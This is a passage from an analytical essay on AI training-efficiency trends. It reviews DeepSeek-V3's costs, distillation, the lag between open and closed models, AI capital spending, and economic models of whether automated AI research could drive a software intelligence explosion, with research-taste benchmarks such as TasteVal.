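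His own dates imply a smaller saving. He placed V3 level with American models 7 to 10 months older. At a rate of 4× a year, the saving over that period would be 2.2× to 3.2×, or about 4.5× to 6.3× after the adjustment for quality. V3 would then be on trend if Sonnet had cost between $25 million and $35 million, which still fits his description.

Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he wrote the essay to defend US restrictions on selling chips to China. He also gave no exact cost for Sonnet, and the factor of 2 for quality is his own judgement. But the GPT-4 comparison, which uses none of his figures, supports his conclusion, and so does Epoch AI's early 2025 estimate that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency. If that estimate is right, V3 surprised people mainly because those labs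 had not published how efficient their own training had become.

### Does cheap training mean that compute matters less?

Nvidia's shares fell about 17% after R1's release, and CTV News attributes the wider selloff in technology stocks to worry that cheaper models would threaten the dominance of companies like Nvidia. In September 2025, DeepSeek published R1's training cost as $294,000. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared this with Amodei's earlier projection that training a model could come to cost $100 billion. The $294,000 covers only the step from V3 to R1, but the total is still far below $100 billion after adding V3's $5.6 million.

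A more careful argument considers how much compute it takes to find new algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each. He concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Researchers limited to the compute used to train GPT-2 could still have developed some of the innovations. If small labs can find such ideas and use them to reach the frontier with a tenth of the compute, then forecasters who rely mainly on the growth of large clusters may be using the wrong indicator.

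However, all three forecasts already assume that better software can replace hardware, and V3 did so at roughly the rate that earlier studies had measured. Showing that compute matters less would require evidence that additional compute now improves models less, and V3's low cost doesn't provide it. DeepSeek could have used the same methods in a training run ten times larger, and nothing in its results suggests that the extra compute would have failed to improve the model. Barnett also found that, among innovations that took significant resources to develop, the compute required has doubled each year, so discoveries that need little compute may become a smaller part of progress.

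The DeepSeek episode counts against forecasts that leave out software progress, and against Cotra's slow efficiency rate of 1.3× a year. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen by only 1.6× between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

### Research spending and distillation

Another response to DeepSeek is that its headline numbers are not very informative because they omit the most important costs. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues' *DeepSeek Debates* (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (the H100 and its variants), shared with High-Flyer, and had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Patel and his colleagues are commercial analysts, and DeepSeek has not confirmed their figures. On their estimate, V3's training run used about 4% of the available chips. Many of the others would have been free for experiments, including the months of work behind V3's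 memory-compression method.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out research, which is a good reason not to treat it as the price of catching up with OpenAI. The omission matters much less for the efficiency estimate, because the figures for GPT-4 and Llama also leave out research, so the estimate compares final training runs.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is a more serious problem because it can reduce the compute used in the final run itself. Patel and colleagues thought that part of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that when *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers said R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, although V3's web data would have included some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, could not rule out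 copying but thought other labs' replications had shown that DeepSeek's recipe works without it.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can make training several times more efficient across a broad range of tasks. The evidence for this is thin. One example is Olmo 3, an open model that beat similar-sized competitors after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. Smaller distilled models also lose more of the original model's performance. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, while models trained on its outputs scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion.

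If distillation reduced V3's compute by a factor of three, DeepSeek would have needed about 10²⁵ FLOP without it, and the saving compared with GPT-4 would fall from 6.4× to about 2×, well below trend. There is no public evidence that V3 benefited this much. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling from Claude, but that doesn't establish how DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024. The possibility of distillation makes V3 weaker evidence for the trend, but it doesn't suggest that compute has stopped mattering, because someone still has to train the teacher model.

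### Catching up is easier than moving the frontier

Distillation is one reason to distinguish catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match an existing model's capability, while frontier progress is improvement in the best models. A lab that is catching up knows its goal is achievable and can learn from published methods and the leading models' outputs. AGI forecasts are about frontier progress, where labs have none of these advantages.

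Aaron Scher's estimates measure catch-up progress. He fitted a line for each level of performance on an index of ten benchmarks, using models released between 2023 and 2025. The lines had a median of 16× a year and a weighted average close to 60×, and they ranged from 2× to about 30,000×. Scher expected 20× for the next year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The estimates may overstate real savings, because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks and because reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use.

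If the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell 16-fold a year, it would have fallen about 130-fold by the time V3 appeared. V3's 6.4-fold saving is consistent with that rate because DeepSeek used some of the available efficiency to save compute and some to build a better model.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* covers both kinds of progress, using 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Its regression splits each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, into the effects of training compute, shared technical progress, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to that model. Compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Below the frontier, the compute major developers needed for a modest score of 15% (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold. DeepSeek's own methods made it only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers,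 a difference that was not statistically significant.

The frontier result, which compares Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, depends partly on a doubtful estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's estimate is 6.4 × 10²⁵, about 60 times lower. With that figure, compute grew about 80-fold between the two models instead of 5,000-fold. If the regression's estimate of the benefit from each tenfold increase in compute is correct, compute would then explain about 60% of the improvement in scores instead of more than 100%. Compute was still the largest factor when Mertens and his co-authors left out all models with such speculative estimates, so that finding is more secure than the 80% to 90% figure. The analysis also excludes reasoning models such as R1, so it may miss an unusually large gain from new methods.

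A rate like Scher's should therefore not go into the efficiency term of a model that predicts frontier capabilities. It is more useful for predicting how soon many developers will be able to afford what only one can afford today.

### Did secret algorithms leave open models behind?

Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to pull away from open models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the labs had stopped publishing their best algorithms. So far the gap has changed little. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open models were three months behind the best closed ones on its general index of capabilities, and in May 2026 it put the lag at four months.

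Other tests show a larger gap. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for. The gap was smallest around R1's release. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities. The best of them was GLM-5.3, from DeepSeek's Chinese competitor Z.ai. These results come from different tests, so they can't be combined into a single trend, but they suggest that general benchmarks understate the lag.

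Aschenbrenner was therefore right at most about the direction, and secrecy may not have caused even the small increase, because open developers also have much less compute. Secrecy also did not protect the most important new method of the period. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, yet several other labs built their own within months, and DeepSeek then published its recipe.

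### Spending after DeepSeek

The companies that buy most compute increased their capital spending after January 2025, which suggests that cheaper training did not reduce demand for it. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' capital spending in 2025 at about $410 billion. Their plans for 2026 total as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. That is slower than the sixfold growth of 2023, but the slowdown began before DeepSeek's releases.

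Amodei had predicted that companies would put any savings into training better models. Economists call the general pattern the Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes more efficient to use and people use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Whether this happens depends on how strongly demand responds. If each task needs a third as much compute, running twice as many tasks uses a third less compute overall, while running five times as many uses two-thirds more. Patel and colleagues saw early signs of the stronger response in rising prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

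Total spending can't show how much of its growth came from efficiency gains, because spending was already rising quickly for other reasons. Companies were competing for customers, and reasoning models and agents need a lot of compute to run, however little they cost to train. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection. If DeepSeek had sharply changed demand for chips in either direction, spending would probably have departed from that trend. Without the efficiency gains, spending might have grown just as fast, or even faster if companies had needed more chips to reach the same results. The figures do rule out the collapse in demand that investors feared, and they give no reason to assume in Davidson's model that a rise in software efficiency will cause an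 offsetting fall in spending.

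## Whether efficiency gains could feed on themselves

The calculations so far extrapolate efficiency growth from measured trends. If AI can do AI research, that growth also depends on how capable AI already is, and progress could speed up without more chips or more human researchers. Davidson built his takeoff model to represent this feedback.

### Davidson's model step by step

Davidson asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and "readily" means that organisations could profitably make the change within a year. His "effective FLOP gap" is the extra effective compute needed to train the second AI compared with the first. His best guess is that the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, but he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible.

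The evidence for the size of the gap is weak. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or about 5 OOMs. Brain size suggests a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain seems to add about 5 IQ points, so a brain ten times larger might add 120, which Davidson thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, which would put the gap at about 2 OOMs.

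He then estimated how quickly developers would cross the gap without any help from AI. Effective compute in the largest training run would grow by 0.7 OOMs a year at first, then by 0.4 once developers could no longer devote a growing share of the world's AI chips to a single run. The average is about 0.5:

4 OOMs ÷ 0.5 OOMs per year = 8 years

The Full Takeoff Model replaces this fixed speed with a simulation. At each step, the effective compute in the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can automate. AI then does that share of software research, hardware research and other work. This automation improves software and chips and grows the economy, which can then spend more on training, so the next run has more effective compute.

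If AI takes over half of all research tasks, human researchers can focus on the other half and do twice as much of it, so research output at least doubles. Unlimited AI labour on the automated half would raise output further, but only to about eight times the original level, because the tasks left to humans become a bottleneck. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of that bottleneck, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. The multiplier is at most about 2 at 20% automation and between 4 and 64 at 75%, so most of the acceleration comes late in the gap.

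With best-guess inputs, crossing the gap in the full model takes about 12 years if AI automates nothing, because the model includes bottlenecks that the simple division leaves out. With automation, it takes about 5 years. Davidson also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median was 3 years, with a tenth of the runs taking less than 0.8 years and another tenth more than 12.5. The median is below 5 partly because the gap can't be very large if AGI needs relatively little compute, and partly because in some runs AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

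Effective compute has since grown by roughly 1 OOM a year, about twice Davidson's average. At that pace, a 4-OOM gap would take about 4 years to cross, ignoring any feedback. But more than half of the recent growth came from physical compute. If physical compute stopped growing and efficiency continued to improve 3× a year, the same gap would take more than 8 years, unless AI sped up the research.

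Aschenbrenner expected AI to speed up algorithmic progress enormously. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) start their talk, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, by quoting his argument that automating AI research is "enough to kick off intense feedback loops". He thought millions of automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At his rate of 0.5 OOMs a year, a decade of progress is 5 OOMs, more than Davidson's whole gap. Davidson guessed that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year, because AGI would increase software research effort more than tenfold.

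### Returns to software research

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips. If the AI doubles the efficiency of its software, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling will take more work.

The balance depends on the returns to software research, often written r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is exactly 1, the extra researchers just make up for the extra difficulty, and efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, leading to a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson,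 2025) argued that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns.

A later estimate of r relied on many judgements. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) started with Epoch AI's work on computer vision and adjusted it five times.

| Consideration | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
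| More efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Some past gains depended on larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, so they are far from sure that it is above 1. If the same research effort produced faster efficiency growth than the computer vision data suggest, r should be higher. If part of the gain came from larger training runs, r should be lower, because a loop running on fixed hardware could not repeat that part.

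To adjust for hardware, Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16, the ratio between two estimates of how long efficiency took to double on ImageNet. Forethought's later doubling times for language models imply almost the same factor, 7/13. But the reduction should be much larger unless automated researchers can find something comparable to the Transformer, which produced nearly all the progress at fixed compute.

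Even an r of 1.2 produces only a gradual acceleration. With Davidson and Houlden's median settings, each doubling initially takes about 3% less time than the last. They also assume that r falls towards zero as software approaches its limit, which they put 6 to 16 OOMs away. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 once software has covered a sixth of that distance, and progress begins to slow.

In the median case, then, most of the speed comes from the initial jump in labour. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times faster. They guess that this would make software progress 8 times faster, with a range of 2 to 32. Their simulations give about a 60% chance that software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. These are years of total progress,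 half of which they attribute to software, so Aschenbrenner's decade of algorithmic progress would count as about five years. Their model therefore gives it a probability between 20% and 60% once AI has automated all the research.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Tadepalli models the period when humans still do part of AI research. He separates two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks.

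Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, AI gets very productive at the automated tasks, but the remaining human tasks limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the company has to spread the same compute across all of them, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of progress, and both returns must exceed 1.

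Capability seems to be improving quickly enough for efficiency gains to feed on themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that humans still do, and that a little under half of the trend came from software. He estimates capability returns at 3.45, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

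Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. He divides its yearly growth by the growth of research staff at leading labs, both in natural logarithms:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Efficiency improved about 2.5× a year while staff grew about 2.4×. The 95% interval for the ratio is 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose his input ranges to cover the published estimates, and the data are too poor to support a precise figure. The efficiency rate alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while his five other inputs together account for 24%. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

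The table shows how the ratio changes at other efficiency rates. The last column uses Tadepalli's highest figure for growth in research inputs, about 3.2× a year, which also counts compute for experiments.

| Efficiency gain per year | Returns, counting staff only | Returns, counting staff and experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.8 |
| 3× | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 2.7 | 2.0 |

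A rate of 10× a year would be well above the threshold on either measure. But the 3× and 10× figures describe training, while Tadepalli's model depends on inference efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. He estimates inference efficiency mainly from the falling price of open models. That fall may be due in large part to distillation from larger models, which would be harder to train if compute were fixed.

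*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, analyzes how better models affect researchers' output. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general index, on which a 1% gain in efficiency is worth about 0.065 points. Efficiency and research inputs both seem to have grown about 3× a year, which puts the returns to research at 1. The feedback loop can therefore sustain itself only if each 0.065-point gain raises research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

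Cunningham and his co-authors estimate that the actual effect has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Anthropic's first coding agent in February 2025. Compounded over 16 points, 9% growth gives roughly a factor of four, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. The authors think the fourfold figure is too high, but they think the effect of each point is increasing.

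The comparison between 9% and 15% depends heavily on the inputs. If efficiency has grown 10× a year while research inputs have still grown 3×, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. If researchers are only twice as productive, which is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the effect is about 4% per point, below even the 7% threshold.

### Would experiments run short of compute?

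Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if AI multiplied the number of researchers while the supply of chips stayed the same, each would have less compute for experiments. Tadepalli's model leaves this problem out, and Davidson and Houlden assume it never puts a hard limit on progress.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace research compute. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly companies switch between two inputs when relative prices change. If it is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort however many AI researchers there are, and an intelligence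 explosion would require each discovery to make the next one easier. In that case, human researchers could have caused an explosion by themselves.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution at 2.58, which means labour and compute are good substitutes. But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the largest ones, and those tests take more compute as the models grow. When Whitfill and Wu measured the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its total research compute, the elasticity fell to about zero. In that case, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

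Both estimates are uncertain. They rest on 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second.

Davidson had questioned the need for near-frontier experiments a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips, and researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments to large models. He also pointed out that the largest training runs had grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments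 were a hard bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

This is a good argument against an elasticity of zero, but it doesn't rule out a weaker bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that larger training runs produced much of the measured efficiency gain. If so, the larger runs could have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new algorithms.

Davidson was answering researchers at Epoch AI, who had borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing. He calculated that at this value, even unlimited AI labour could make software progress only about 6 times faster. He thinks a limit below 10 times is implausible, because abundant labour could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop the failures early. But he gave only a 10% to 40% chance that software alone would add 5 OOMs of effective compute within a year, the amount in Aschenbrenner's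 claim.

Training compute could also become a bottleneck, because the best new algorithms may work only in very large training runs. But Cunningham and his co-authors suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, AI researchers could look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as academic labs often do now. Nobody knows how many such small-run algorithms exist.

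### Better choices of experiment

A company with limited compute can also make progress by choosing its experiments well. This skill, which forecasters call research taste, is central to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* of December 2025. Davidson estimated AGI's compute requirement partly from the brain and modeled automation as a growing share of tasks. The AI Futures model instead extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete to predict when AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, and it models research taste separately. After AI has automated coding, a shortage of experiment compute limits the value of further coding gains, so acceleration depends mainly on taste. In simulations where taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability can take less time than the last, even with no extra compute. In others, the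 acceleration dies out, and superintelligence does not arrive until compute grows.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this skill. They gave AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model, and up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Each model could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

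Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every 3 months. For problems like these, the result supports Davidson's view that better thinking can replace some experiment compute.

It is much weaker evidence about experiments near the frontier, which are the ones in dispute. Every problem fit on a single chip and came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although the sample was too small to be sure of the drop. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for an original component and found none, and the human experts didn't produce one either.

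Jaffe and Sherburn then put their rate of improvement into the AI Futures model. This raised the probability that taste alone could sustain an acceleration from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as quickly in frontier research as it did on their eight problems. Even on those problems, the quality of the models' final results, regardless of compute, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.
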